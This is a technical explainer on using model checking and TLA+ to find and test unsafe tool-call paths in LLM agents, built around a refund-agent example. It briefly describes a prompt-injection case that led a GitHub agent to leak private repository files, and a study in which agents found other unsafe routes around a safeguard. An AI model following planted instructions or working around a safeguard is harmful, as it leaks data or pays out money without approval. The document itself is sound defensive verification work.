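# Using model checking to find and test unsafe paths in tool-using AI agents

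## Tool-using agents and what a model checker does

Model checking is an automatic way of finding out whether a system can break a rule. An engineer writes a finite description of the system, called the model, and a program called the model checker searches it for a sequence of steps that breaks the rule. Hardware and software companies have used the method for decades on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. A newer candidate for model checking is the AI agent, a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task ends. Such agents edit code, handle bookings and cancellations, and in some settings move money, and many of these actions are hard to undo.

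The danger with agents often lies in a sequence of actions that are each harmless alone. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which instructions planted by an attacker led an agent to read files from a private repository and then publish their contents in a public one. Coding agents routinely read files and publish changes, but the leak came from doing one after the other with the same data. A model checker looks for unsafe sequences of permitted steps like this one.

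### One turn of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail the loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which is typical of tool-using agents. The language model is run by ordinary software called the harness. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the working environment and the user's message. It sends this prompt to the language model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. If the language model returns a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the language model again. The loop stops when the language model returns an answer for the user without another tool call.

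The language model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions. Each new prompt contains all of the previous one, so the prompt keeps growing, and a tool result from early in the task can still influence a much later tool call. When the prompt gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute.

The meaning of "turn" varies. Bolin applies it to everything between a user's message and the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, a system that speeds agents up by starting tool calls early, use it for one response of the language model, together with the calls it triggers and their results. The smaller unit is more useful for model checking because it corresponds roughly to one step. In 212 published runs of coding agents, Yu and colleagues count an average of 242 of these smaller turns and 266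 tool calls per run.

*FinHarness* (2026), which deals with agents in finance, puts the choice of the next call into a formula. At step t the agent picks an action a_t, consisting of a tool and its arguments, on the basis of the history

h_t = (u_1 … u_k, a_1 … a_(t−1), o_1 … o_(t−1)),

where the u are the user's messages, the a are the earlier actions and the o are the results that came back. The rule that leads from history to action is the agent's policy. Nobody wrote this rule down. It came out of training, and because the language model's output involves random sampling, the same history can lead to different calls on different days. The harness is another matter: programmers wrote it, and other programmers can read it line by line.

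A restriction on the agent can work through the policy or be enforced outside it, and the two are far from equivalent. Codex inserts a message into the prompt that explains which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask the user for permission, but the policy may not comply. Codex also runs shell commands in a sandbox, which restricts them regardless of what the language model produces. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, though, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must enforce their own guardrails. In *FinHarness*, a wrapper intercepts each proposed call before it runs and approves it, blocks it or adds a warning to the history. Doshi and colleagues want all safety rules enforced outside the policy, "rather than hoping the agent will follow rules".

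### A refund agent

A small example shows the whole method. A shop runs a customer-service agent with three tools, which let it select an order, ask a member of staff to approve a refund for that order, and issue a refund. The shop's one rule is that the agent must not refund an order unless a person has approved a refund for that order. An approval for a ten-pound order does not cover a nine-hundred-pound one, even if the same customer placed both in the same hour.

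Customers can type anything, including that the manager has already agreed to a refund. The language model may act on that claim and call for a refund at the wrong moment. Whether the shop then pays the refund depends on the harness, particularly on what it records about earlier approvals and what it checks before running a refund.

### States, paths and counterexamples

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France independently proposed model checking in the early 1980s. The name comes from logic, where a structure that makes a formula true is called a "model" of that formula.

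The structure in question is a transition system, M = (S, S0, R, L), with these four parts:

- S is a finite set of states. A state is one assignment of values to all the variables of the model. For the refund agent the variables might record which order the agent has selected, which orders have approval and which orders the shop has refunded.
- S0 is the set of states in which the system can start.
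- R is a set of pairs of states. The pair (s, t) belongs to R if the system can get from s to t in one step.
- L attaches to each state the basic facts that hold there, such as "order 1 has approval".

Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) give a similar definition in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, but also require every state to have at least one successor. A finished task can meet this requirement if its last state leads back to itself.

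Several pairs in R may begin with the same state. For example, after a request for approval, the staff member may agree or refuse, so R contains a step for each answer. This choice is nondeterministic, meaning that the model assigns no probabilities to the alternatives and the checker tries them all. The language model's choice of the next tool call can be represented in the same way.

A path starts in S0 and moves along pairs in R. The example below shows the action for each step in italics. If the harness runs every refund call without looking anything up, the model allows this path: nothing selected; *select order 1*; order 1 selected; *issue refund*; order 1 refunded without approval. A trace is what the real agent did in a real run, and most of the difficulty with agents comes from differences between traces and the paths in the model.

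The shop's rule is a safety property: some bad thing never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, make the idea exact. Take an execution σ to be an infinite sequence of states, and write σ_i for its first i states. A property P is a safety property if, for every σ that violates P,

there is some i ≥ 0 such that, for every infinite continuation β, the sequence σ_i β also violates P.

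Each violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that comes later can repair it. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) calls the path up to that point a "bad prefix". In the shop, the bad prefix ends with the unapproved refund. Even if a manager approves the refund a minute later, or the customer sends the money back, the money still went out without approval. By definition, then, a violation of a safety property always shows in a finite path.

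The requirement that every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets a decision is different, because the decision might still arrive after any finite wait, so no finite path can violate it. Alpern and Schneider call such requirements liveness properties, and they prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A check of safety alone would pass an agent that never refunds anybody, since that agent never breaks the shop's rule. Designers can often make a vague requirement precise enough that a finite path can violate it. Doshi and colleagues do this for an agent that reschedules meetings. They start with the requirement that it promptly notify the attendees of a change, and they end with a rule that an email to every attendee must directly follow each update. A path then violates the rule if any other call comes directly after an update.

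Testing can reveal a violation only if it shows up within a finite number of steps. A tester can run an agent for twenty steps and see a bad prefix, but cannot run it forever. If the model is finite, the length of the paths that need to be searched is also limited. When the variables record enough for a single state to reveal the violation, a shortest path to a bad state never repeats a state, so it has fewer steps than the model has states.

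A path that violates the property is a counterexample. It is also a witness, meaning a path that shows something can happen. For example, a counterexample to "the shop never pays an unapproved refund" is a witness for "the shop can pay an unapproved refund". Clarke recalls that the first model checker, EMC, did not produce such paths and that Michael Browne added them to its successor in 1984. Clarke considers it impossible to overestimate their importance, and some people use model checking only to get them. Someone testing an agent also mainly needs the path, because a result of "false" alone doesn't include a sequence of steps to try.

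### Every path of a model, some runs of the agent

A test runs the agent itself. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026), the tester runs the agent in an environment prepared for a particular safety case and records its observable actions and the final state of the environment. A verifier then inspects both records and confirms a violation only if the executed actions and their effects support it. A confirmed violation is very strong evidence because the agent actually did it. A clean result is much weaker evidence because it covers only one run, and a sequence that the agent produces once in ten thousand runs will probably not appear in a thousand.

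The model checker covers every path of the model, including the infinitely many that go round in circles. It manages this by exploring states and not whole paths. Starting from S0, it follows each pair in R, marks the states it reaches, and stops when no new ones turn up. Two paths that arrive at the same state have the same future, so the checker needs to explore that future only once. Ten calls chosen freely from three tools can come in 59,049 different orders, but if all those orders lead to only forty distinct states, the checker has forty states to visit. (The bad news is that the number of states multiplies with every variable added, a problem known as state explosion.)

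This makes model checking good at finding gaps that tests miss. *Agentproof* (2026) checks agents' workflow graphs before deployment and reports defects such as missing human approval steps. Tools that monitor a running agent cannot detect such a gap unless a test happens to trigger the defective path.

Doshi and colleagues' calendar agent has three tools, which let it list events, change an event and send an email. They worry that it will move a meeting to make room for a medical appointment and then mention the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. They described the system in Alloy, a modelling language based on logic, and had its analyser explore all executions up to a bounded length. Without safety rules, the analyser quickly found counterexamples, such as private data flowing into an external email. With the rules in place, including steps such as confirmation by the user,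 it found none. They also checked that the rules still allowed harmless paths, in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and notifies the participants. This check is worth copying because a model in which nothing can happen also has no violations.

However, the result concerns a design. The Alloy model contains execution steps, tool functions and labelled messages. The work did not use a language model, and the software that would enforce the rules on a running agent was still only planned.

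### Can such a path serve as a test?

In hardware, the gap between the model and the real system is narrow. Clarke and colleagues say that generating exact finite models from circuit designs is relatively straightforward, and they credit much of model checking's early success to this. For ordinary software, the modeller has to leave out detail, so the checker may return a spurious path, which the model allows but the real system cannot take. The standard remedy is to try the path on the real system. If the system cannot follow it, the modeller refines the model and runs the checker again.

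This routine is harder to apply to an agent, because the agent's main component is a neural network far too large to write out as a state machine. The model can include the harness, the tools and the staff's possible answers, but it needs a stand-in for the language model. The simplest stand-in is a free choice among all the tool calls. If the rest of the model is faithful and a search using this stand-in finds no violation, the result is strong because it holds whatever the language model chooses. A counterexample is harder to interpret. It shows that the modelled harness would allow a certain sequence, but not whether the language model would ever produce it. A single trial on the real agent does not settle this either, because the agent may decline nineteen times and comply on the twentieth.

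This raises the question of whether a path found in a model can be used to test an agent whose main component is not in that model.

Unlikely-looking paths may be worth taking seriously. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that carry out customer transactions. A safeguard blocked 94% of the unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on a single study. If it holds up, blocking the obvious unsafe call is not enough, and a list of the remaining unsafe routes would be useful.

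For the refund agent, the tester first builds a formal model of the orders, the approvals, and the conditions under which the harness runs each call. The tester then writes the shop's rule as a property that a program can evaluate. The model checker searches the model's states and either returns a path to an unapproved refund or exhausts the states without finding one. If it returns a path, the tester builds a sandbox with invented orders and a scripted member of staff, puts the real agent in the situation that the path describes, and records the traces of many runs. If the agent pays out the unapproved refund, the shop has a real defect to repair. If the language model makes the call and the harness refuses it, the formal model described the harness incorrectly. If the language model never makes the call, the tester has to judge how reliably a finite number of runs predicts the next one.

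## Writing a finite model of the agent system

A model for safety checking describes the harness in detail because the harness determines which tool calls take effect. The model represents tools and people only by the answers they can give. It replaces the language model with a free choice, at each step, among all the tool calls the harness would accept.

Verification tools have long had a command, "havoc", that gives a variable an arbitrary value. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies it to agents by representing the language model as a procedure with no body, which may return any value of the type Action. This type lists the external effects that the harness permits. The blog post *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* describes the same idea more loosely, treating the language model as a process that can return any string at every step.

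The model can then leave out the conversation. A customer's message matters to safety only because it may influence the next tool call, and the model already allows any tool call after any message. The same is true of the prompt, instructions planted in a web page, and the whole history h_t.

### Why a clean result holds for any language model

Write h_0, h_1, h_2, … for the states that the harness and its tools pass through in a real run, and let α be the function that keeps only the variables in the model and drops everything else. Suppose the modeller has got two things right:

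- α(h_0) belongs to S0, the model's starting states.
- Whenever a tool call can take the real software from h to h′, the pair (α(h), α(h′)) belongs to R, the model's steps.

Then α(h_0), α(h_1), α(h_2), … is a path of the finite model, because it starts in S0 and every further step lies in R. So if no path of the finite model reaches a bad state, no real run reaches one either. The argument does not depend on the policy, because the finite model contains every sequence of calls the harness would accept, whether the language model is careless, capable or following an attacker's instructions. Random sampling makes no difference, since each run still yields one definite sequence. The shop can therefore replace the language model and keep the result, as long as the harness stays the same.

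A model that meets these conditions is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. Moon and Varshney prove a more general theorem of this kind, check the proof by machine, and apply it to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. Their guarantee assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the interface in the model, a condition they call effect exclusivity. If the refund agent can also open the payment provider's website in a browser, a check that finds no unsafe path through the refund tool does not cover refunds made through the browser.

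The model should also leave the agent's choice free, except where software enforces a restriction. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) models groups of agents that share resources and send each other messages. Where an agent may either approve a document or ask for revisions, the model contains both branches, and the checker explores both even if a given language model would almost always take one. But the model also fixes the order of each agent's steps, and at run time this order is only an instruction in the prompt. The software checks only that the design declares each message and each lock. All 48 designs passed the model checker, which had looked for deadlocks among other things, but agents still deadlocked in 8.8% of the runs with this software check because they took steps out of order.

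*Pre-QED* (2026) describes a similar case in ordinary software. A tool called OSS-Verify can prove a certain library crash-free for every input up to 64 MB, yet the library contains an out-of-bounds read that any legitimate program triggers by reading twice from the same handle. The proof is correct, but it covers only one fixed way of calling the library, which never reads twice. For the same reason, a model checker would find no unsafe path in a refund model where the agent always selects one order, gets approval and then refunds that order.

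### Spurious paths

A path of the model that the real system never takes can have two causes, which call for different responses.

The checker may return a path that is impossible in the real system because the modeller left out a check. Suppose the payment provider rejects refunds on orders older than ninety days, but the model has no dates. The checker may then return a path that refunds a two-year-old order. This path is spurious in the strict sense, and the modeller can remove it by adding the order's age to the model.

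Other paths would run on the real software if the language model made the calls, but nobody expects it to. For example, the agent might refund an order that no customer has mentioned. Adding detail about the harness to the finite model won't remove such a path. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* calls the free choice "almost too conservative" for this reason and says it is hard to tell a real design flaw from an artefact of the finite model. For most systems, the paper leans towards the simpler method of searching a graph of tools, permissions and data flows for known dangerous combinations. This takes less work, but it finds only combinations somebody has thought of.

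### The refund model

The model of the shop's agent has four variables:

- *current* is the order the agent has selected: none, A or B.
- *flag* is true or false, and it is all that the harness stores about approvals.
- *approved* is the set of orders that a person has approved.
- *refunded* is the set of orders that the shop has refunded.

Two orders are enough for the model to confuse one order with another. The variables have 3, 2, 4 and 4 possible values, so there are at most 96 states. The whole model fits in a few lines of TLA+, a modelling language that AWS, MongoDB and many others use, as Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2026), in *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?*, report:

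```
Init      == current = "none" /\ flag = FALSE
             /\ approved = {} /\ refunded = {}

Select(o) == current' = o
             /\ UNCHANGED <<flag, approved, refunded>>

Approve   == current # "none"
             /\ flag' = TRUE
             /\ approved' = approved \cup {current}
             /\ UNCHANGED <<current, refunded>>

Refund    == flag
             /\ refunded' = refunded \cup {current}
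             /\ UNCHANGED <<current, flag, approved>>

Next      == Select("A") \/ Select("B") \/ Approve \/ Refund
```

A variable with a prime stands for its value after the step, `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `#` means "is not equal to" and `\cup` adds to a set. *Init* describes the starting state and *Next* describes R. The last line is a simplified version of the language model, in which any of the four calls may come next, provided the harness would run it. The harness runs a refund whenever the flag is true.

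The defect is in *Select*, which leaves the flag unchanged. After a staff member approves a refund for A, the flag stays true when the agent moves on to B, and the harness has no record of which order the approval was for. A programmer could easily make this mistake, because a single flag works if every conversation concerns one order.

The modeller adds *approved*, which has no counterpart in the real harness, because the shop's rule is about what a person approved, and the flag alone doesn't preserve that. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, recommends such auxiliary variables for properties that depend on more than one step. These variables must only record what happens in the model. If *Refund* checked *approved*, the model would include a safeguard that the shop's harness lacks.

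The model leaves out amounts, names, dates and the wording of messages because the harness in this example doesn't look at them when it runs or refuses a refund. It is good practice to decide what to include and leave out before writing the model. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which AI systems write models of existing software, gives each task a list of actions to include and a list of things to leave out. One task models a spinlock, a simple lock that a waiting program keeps trying until it is free. Its first list has locking, unlocking, the indivisible operation that tests and sets the lock, and the repeated trying, and its second list includes debug formatting.

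### Tool results, failures and human answers

The model also treats the behaviour of everything else outside the harness as a free choice. The *Approve* action above covers the case where the member of staff says yes. A refusal or no answer changes none of the four variables, and TLA+ always permits steps that change nothing, so neither needs its own action.

Failures are harder to model. If the payment service times out, the money may or may not have been sent, and the harness can't determine which, so the model must allow both outcomes. The model already covers a retry by the language model, because *Refund* is available again at the next step, but the modeller must add an automatic retry inside the harness if it can change anything. The model can't currently represent a double payment, because adding A to a set that already contains A has no effect. To catch one, the modeller would replace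 *refunded* with a count for each order, capped at two. The set is enough here because the shop's rule concerns only approval.

People can also have powers that the harness does not limit. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves that a certain agent architecture preserves its rules whatever the agents propose, whether through error or attack, but the architecture lets a human supervisor commit changes that break them. If the shop's staff can refund orders from their own screens, the modeller must decide whether to include those refunds in the model.

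In the model, *Refund* checks the flag and pays in one indivisible step. This is accurate if the harness runs one call at a time. If it runs calls in parallel, another call may come between the check and the payment, so the model needs a separate step for each. Sterling gives an example in which two agents share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each checks only its own records. When both spend, they exceed the budget, although either payment alone would have been fine. The approval may have the same problem if staff take ten minutes to answer and the agent selects another order in the meantime.

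### Free text, code execution and new tools

The refund tool takes an order from a short list, but many tools take text, and there are far too many possible texts to try. Usually the harness distinguishes only a few kinds of input. If it compares a refund amount with a limit of 100 pounds, the model needs two amounts, one on each side of the limit. If the tool has a field for a reason and no software reads it, the model can omit that field.

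In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) applies this reduction systematically to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill declares a set D of capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. A function maps each tool call y to its capability cap(y) if cap(y) is in D, and to "deny" otherwise. If a skill declares ten capabilities, the language model has at most eleven distinguishable outputs at each step, however much text it writes.

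This does not help when the meaning of the text matters. Moon and Varshney exclude properties such as truthfulness from their method because no check on the form of a call can enforce them. The model can, however, capture part of that meaning with a label. Doshi and colleagues, for instance, labelled the messages of their calendar agent. Each email is then marked as private or not private, and the label stays with the data as it moves.

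Tools that run code are harder to model. When the scripts exist in advance, Metere analyses them without running them and computes a set of effects. The set must include every effect the scripts could have, but it may also include others, which produce spurious paths. When the language model writes the code during the task, there is nothing to analyse beforehand, so the modeller has to assume that running code can have any effect the sandbox permits. If the sandbox has no network access and no payment credentials, running code changes none of the four variables. If it does have the credentials, running code can refund any order, and the checker will report an unapproved refund in a single step, which the real system also allows.

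Some agents also gain tools during a run, for example by connecting to an outside server. A model's list of actions is fixed when the model is written, so a check that finds no violations does not cover tools added later. The simplest solution is a harness that refuses tools not on the list. Otherwise, the modeller can repeat the check whenever the list changes, or add an action for an unknown tool that can have any effect the permissions allow. That action often leads straight to a violation, which may be a good argument for tighter permissions.

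### Writing the model by hand or extracting it from code

TLA+ describes a system as a set of states and actions, as in the refund model. PlusCal looks more like a program, with loops and an `either/or` for free choices, and a translator turns it into TLA+. Promela, the language of another model checker called SPIN, describes processes that run side by side. The choice hardly matters for an example as small as the refund agent, but PlusCal may suit a harness with a long fixed sequence of steps, and Promela may suit a harness with several agents that exchange messages.

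In all three, a person can write the model by hand after reading the harness. This gives full control over what to leave out, but it takes time, and even an expert can misunderstand the system. *Interactive symbolic testing with TLA+, Apalache, and LLMs* (Konnov, 2026) describes a TLA+ model of a simple file-transfer protocol that took Konnov 13 hours to write from the published standards. Konnov has developed a model checker for TLA+ for years, but the model "did not survive testing" against real servers, and one of the corrections reads "my understanding of TFTP timeouts was wrong".

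Alternatively, a program can produce the model. In *As You Wish* (2026), which concerns farm robots, a language model writes a mission in a structured format, and a converter translates the mission into Promela for SPIN to check. *Agentproof* extracts its workflow graphs from agent code automatically. Another approach is to learn a model from recorded runs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) prefer a mechanical translation for checking an implementation because its mistakes are systematic, so correcting one translation rule corrects every model that uses it. But the translation needs a language with precisely defined behaviour, and a harness is often a mixture of application code, configuration files and calls to outside services. For an abstract design, Tolmach and Klaus think a hand-written model may be the right choice, provided somebody shows it covers the relevant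 behaviour of the software.

A language model can also read the code and write the TLA+. This is fast, but unlike a verified translator, it doesn't guarantee that the TLA+ matches the code's behavior. The translation may leave out an error path without anyone noticing.

### Trace validation

The model may be wrong, whoever writes it. A modeller who reads the refund harness carelessly might write a *Select* that clears the flag, because a sensible harness would do so. The checker would then report no errors, and the shop would deploy the harness with the defect still in it.

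Trace validation is the usual way to catch such mistakes. Engineers add logging to the software, run it, and ask whether the model allows what the log records. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, state the question as follows. Let S be the set of finite paths of the model, and let T be the set of state sequences that fit the log. If the log leaves out some variables, T contains a sequence for every way of filling them in. The trace passes if

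S ∩ T ≠ ∅,

that is, if at least one way of filling the gaps gives a path of the model.

TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, can check whether the model allows the behavior recorded in a log. The engineer adds a variable that holds the current line number of the log and restricts every action so that it can happen only if it agrees with that line. Each step moves to the next line. If TLC reaches the end of the log, the trace passes. If not, TLC can show the longest initial part of the log that the model allows, and the engineer looks for the mismatch where that part ends.

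If the agent selects A, obtains approval and then selects B, a log that includes the flag shows it as true after the third call, but the careless model allows only false. The trace fails, and the modeller finds the mistake. If the log leaves out the flag, TLC fills in false and the trace passes, unless the agent goes on to refund B. Cirstea and colleagues warn of this effect and give the extreme case of a log that records only the number of steps. Sparse logs can also slow the check. For a protocol with 16 participants besides the coordinator, TLC visited 91 states when the log was complete, but its ordinary search did not finish within an hour when the log had only event names. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2025) reports that searching one path to its end before trying the next cut the time for one trace from an hour to under a second.

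A failed trace alone doesn't show whether the program or the model is at fault. Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every system they tried. One program counted a repeated message twice, which was a real bug. One model didn't allow a machine to send itself a message, although this was valid behavior in the program. Other mismatches arose because the program did in one step what the model did in two.

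Their largest case, Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), closely resembles the method for agents. CCF uses a protocol that keeps several machines in agreement. The team wrote a model from the source code, corrected it with traces from existing tests, and ran the model checker, which found serious violations of safety properties. They turned the counterexamples into new tests, which confirmed previously unknown problems in the real software. Kuppe adds in *Trace Validation* that about a dozen runs were enough to find two significant data-loss issues.

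Passing traces are evidence that the model allows whatever the software does, which a clean result depends on. This evidence covers only the runs in the log, and Cirstea and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. Passing traces give no evidence against spurious paths, because a model that allows everything passes every trace. To test whether the software can do what the model allows, Konnov has the model checker choose the next step, sends the corresponding command to the real software, and compares the response with what the model allows. In two weeks, this found two bugs in file-transfer servers and many mistakes in the model.

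Software also changes after the check, so the CCF team runs trace validation automatically with every change to the code. Couvrat (2026), in *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production*, describes a system at the monitoring company Datadog that compares the behaviour of live services with their TLA+ models. The system found a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed.

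### Models written by AI

SysMoBench measures how well AI systems write such models. It covers eleven real systems, from a spinlock of about two hundred lines to ZooKeeper's procedure for electing a leader among several machines. Its four phases test whether the TLA+ is valid, whether TLC can run it, whether it agrees with traces of the real code, and whether it satisfies properties the system should have. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that language models handled the spinlock well, but the best conformance score was 15% on etcd, a widely used database that implements the Raft protocol for keeping machines in agreement.

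The benchmark's team reported on newer language models in a 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems research. Validity was close to perfect, but scores averaged only about 46% for conformance and 41% for the properties. When the team asked Claude to model etcd's code, it returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which has little to do with etcd's details.

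A model of ZooKeeper had two kinds of error. It kept old votes from each machine, while the real code keeps only the latest, so the model reached states that ZooKeeper never enters. Errors like this produce spurious paths. The model also ignored any message from a later election round, whereas the real code first updates its own round and then handles the message. As a result, the model lacked states that the real system enters in every election. This second kind of error is far worse for a safety check, because a checker would miss any bug in the missing states.

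To locate such errors, the team splits each trace into single steps and checks each step separately, which gives a pass rate for each action. In one run, an action had no pass rate because the tests had never exercised that part of the code. The refund harness would have a similar gap if every test conversation involved only one order.

These scores describe language models that answer without much assistance. Specula, an agent that the same team built for writing TLA+, gets full marks for conformance and properties on the current tasks. In *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), the software-testing company Antithesis had Claude Fable 5.2 derive TLA+ models from two production versions of Raft, by etcd and HashiCorp. The team alternated between model checking, tests of the real code and attempts at proof, each of which exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the model. They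 stopped when they could prove the models safe and every test run conformed to them. People still had to review the safety properties and say which features to include. The work was worth doing because a correct design doesn't guarantee correct code. The Raft algorithm has had a formal model for years, but Lim's *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs in every version that Antithesis tested.

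The case closest to agents concerns a harness, the Claude Agent SDK, which is a toolkit for building agents. In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the SDK in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which parallel operations finish.

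Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the verification company Runtime Verification, replied that the bugs were real and the result good news, but that such a run does not establish that the code is correct. A checked proof shows that a theorem follows from a model. Someone still has to check that the model matches the code and that the theorem expresses what people want, and when an AI system writes the model, the theorem and the proof, perhaps nobody does. I think this is right. The 16 fixes are still convincing because an engineer can confirm in the code any bug found with a model, however poor the model was, whereas a clean result has no such independent confirmation.

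Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, which takes fairly little effort. The refund harness is small enough to check thoroughly this way. Two orders give four possible calls, and so 4,096 sequences of six calls. A script can send all of them to the harness without a language model, using a simulated staff member who always says yes, and compare the flag and the refunds with those in the finite model after every call.

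## Stating the safety property and finding a violating path

The refund model describes what the harness allows. To search it, a model checker also needs an exact statement of what counts as a violation. The shop's rule in English is that the agent must not refund an order unless a person has approved a refund for that order. In the model, *refunded* and *approved* are sets of orders, so the rule becomes

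refunded ⊆ approved,

meaning that every refunded order is also an approved one. A condition that must hold in every reachable state is an invariant. The checker can test an invariant on one state at a time, without knowing how the model got there.

This works because the modeller included a record of past approvals in the state. Many rules for agents concern the order of actions, such as running the tests before merging a change, and people state them without such a record in mind. Temporal logic can express these rules directly.

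### From a sentence to a formula

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds operators to ordinary logic that refer to positions along a path. Amir Pnueli proposed it for reasoning about programs in 1977. Three operators are enough for most of the rules here:

- G p ("globally"): p holds now and at every later step.
- F p ("finally"): p holds now or at some later step.
- p W q ("weak until"): p holds at every step before the first q, and forever if q never comes.

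Let approve_A stand for a person approving a refund for order A, and refund_A for the shop paying it. With ¬ for "not", the rule for order A is

(¬refund_A) W approve_A,

and order B needs the same formula with B in place of A. The more common operator U, the ordinary "until", would be a mistake here. It requires q to happen eventually, so the formula would count a conversation as a violation if the staff member simply turned the refund down.

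The formula also allows any number of refunds for an order after one approval, a point the English sentence leaves open. A shop that wants a separate approval for each payment needs a stricter rule, and it is better to find this out while writing the formula than after refunding an order twice.

### Monitor automata

A program can translate such a formula into a monitor automaton, a small state machine that reads the actions one by one and enters a failure state when they break the property. The monitor for order A starts in the state "waiting" and moves as follows:

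| Monitor state | on approve A | on refund A | on any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | approved | failed | waiting |
| approved | approved | approved | approved |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

The monitor cannot leave the state "failed", and the path up to the point where it enters that state is a bad prefix. To require a new approval for every payment, the designer changes one transition, so that a refund in the state "approved" returns the monitor to "waiting".

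The sets *approved* and *refunded* in the refund model do the same job as these monitors, but the modeller wrote them by hand. A smaller model with only *current* and *flag*, combined with one monitor for each order, produces the same counterexample.

### Common patterns

Most rules for agents fit a few patterns. In the table, F≤k means "within k steps".

| Rule | Formula | Kind | What a counterexample looks like |
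|---|---|---|---|
| never a | G ¬a | safety | a finite path that ends with a |
| b only after a | (¬b) W a | safety | a finite path that ends with b and contains no a |
| b within k steps of a | G(a → F≤k b) | safety | a finite path with an a and then k steps without b |
| b eventually after a | G(a → F b) | liveness | an infinite path with an a and then no b |

A monitor for "never a" needs two states, and one for "b only after a" needs three. A monitor for "b within k steps of a" has k + 2 states, because it counts down the remaining steps. The calendar agent's rule that an email to every attendee must directly follow each update is this last pattern with k = 1. TraceFix checked its designs for deadlock, and ruling out deadlock is a "never a" property where a is a state with no possible next step.

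The requirement "b eventually after a" is a liveness property, so any counterexample to it is infinite. In a finite model, the counterexample can always take the form of a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. Suppose the shop also wanted every selected order to be approved eventually. The refund model violates this if the agent keeps alternating between selecting order A and order B forever. To find such loops, a checker usually negates the formula and builds an automaton that accepts infinite paths that visit certain marked states infinitely often. It then searches for a reachable loop through a marked state.

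Many of these loops are uninteresting, since nobody expects an agent to switch between two orders forever. Modellers exclude them with fairness assumptions, for example that a step which always remains possible will eventually happen. This is reasonable for a computer's scheduler but harder to justify for a language model or a busy member of staff. Tests also can't run a loop forever, so it is often better to choose a number k and check "b within k steps of a".

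### Searching for the shortest violation

To check a safety property, the model checker runs the model and the monitor together as one system, called their product. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the model and q is a state of the monitor. If an action takes the model from s to s′ and the monitor from q to q′, the product has a step from (s, q) to (s′, q′). The model violates the property exactly when the product can reach a pair in which q is "failed". The checker can therefore search the reachable pairs instead of examining every sequence separately. It has at most |S| · |Q| pairs to visit, where S is the set of model states and Q is the set of monitor states.

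Breadth-first search visits them in order of their distance from the start:

```
queue := the starting states
while the queue is not empty:
    take the state s at the front of the queue
    for every action a that leads from s to a state t:
        if t is new:
            parent[t] := (s, a)
            if t breaks the rule:
                follow the parents back from t, return the path, stop
            put t at the end of the queue
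```

The starting states need the same test before the loop begins. The entry parent[t] is a parent pointer that records how the search first reached t, so the checker can recover the whole path from the last state. Because the queue holds nearer states ahead of more distant ones, the first violation the search finds is also one with the fewest actions. Short paths are particularly valuable for agents because the language model has to make every tool call in the path during the test.

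The refund model needs no separate monitor, so the checker only has to test the invariant in each new state. In TLA+ the invariant takes one line:

```
Safe == refunded \subseteq approved
```

The search then goes as follows:

| Actions taken | New states | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | nothing selected |
| 1 | 2 | A selected; B selected |
| 2 | 2 | A selected and approved; B selected and approved |
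| 3 | 4 | A approved and B selected; A approved and refunded; B approved and A selected; B approved and refunded |

All nine states satisfy the rule. The fourth action breaks it:

```
action      current   flag    approved   refunded
(start)     none      FALSE   {}         {}
select A    A         FALSE   {}         {}
approve     A         TRUE    {A}        {}
select B    B         TRUE    {A}        {}
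refund B    B         TRUE    {A}        {B}
```

In the last state, the shop has refunded B, but a person has approved only A. The harness ran the refund because the flag was still true from the approval of A. If the search tries actions in the order *Next* lists them, this last state is the eleventh distinct state it finds. In the only other violation of the same length, a person approves B and the shop refunds A.

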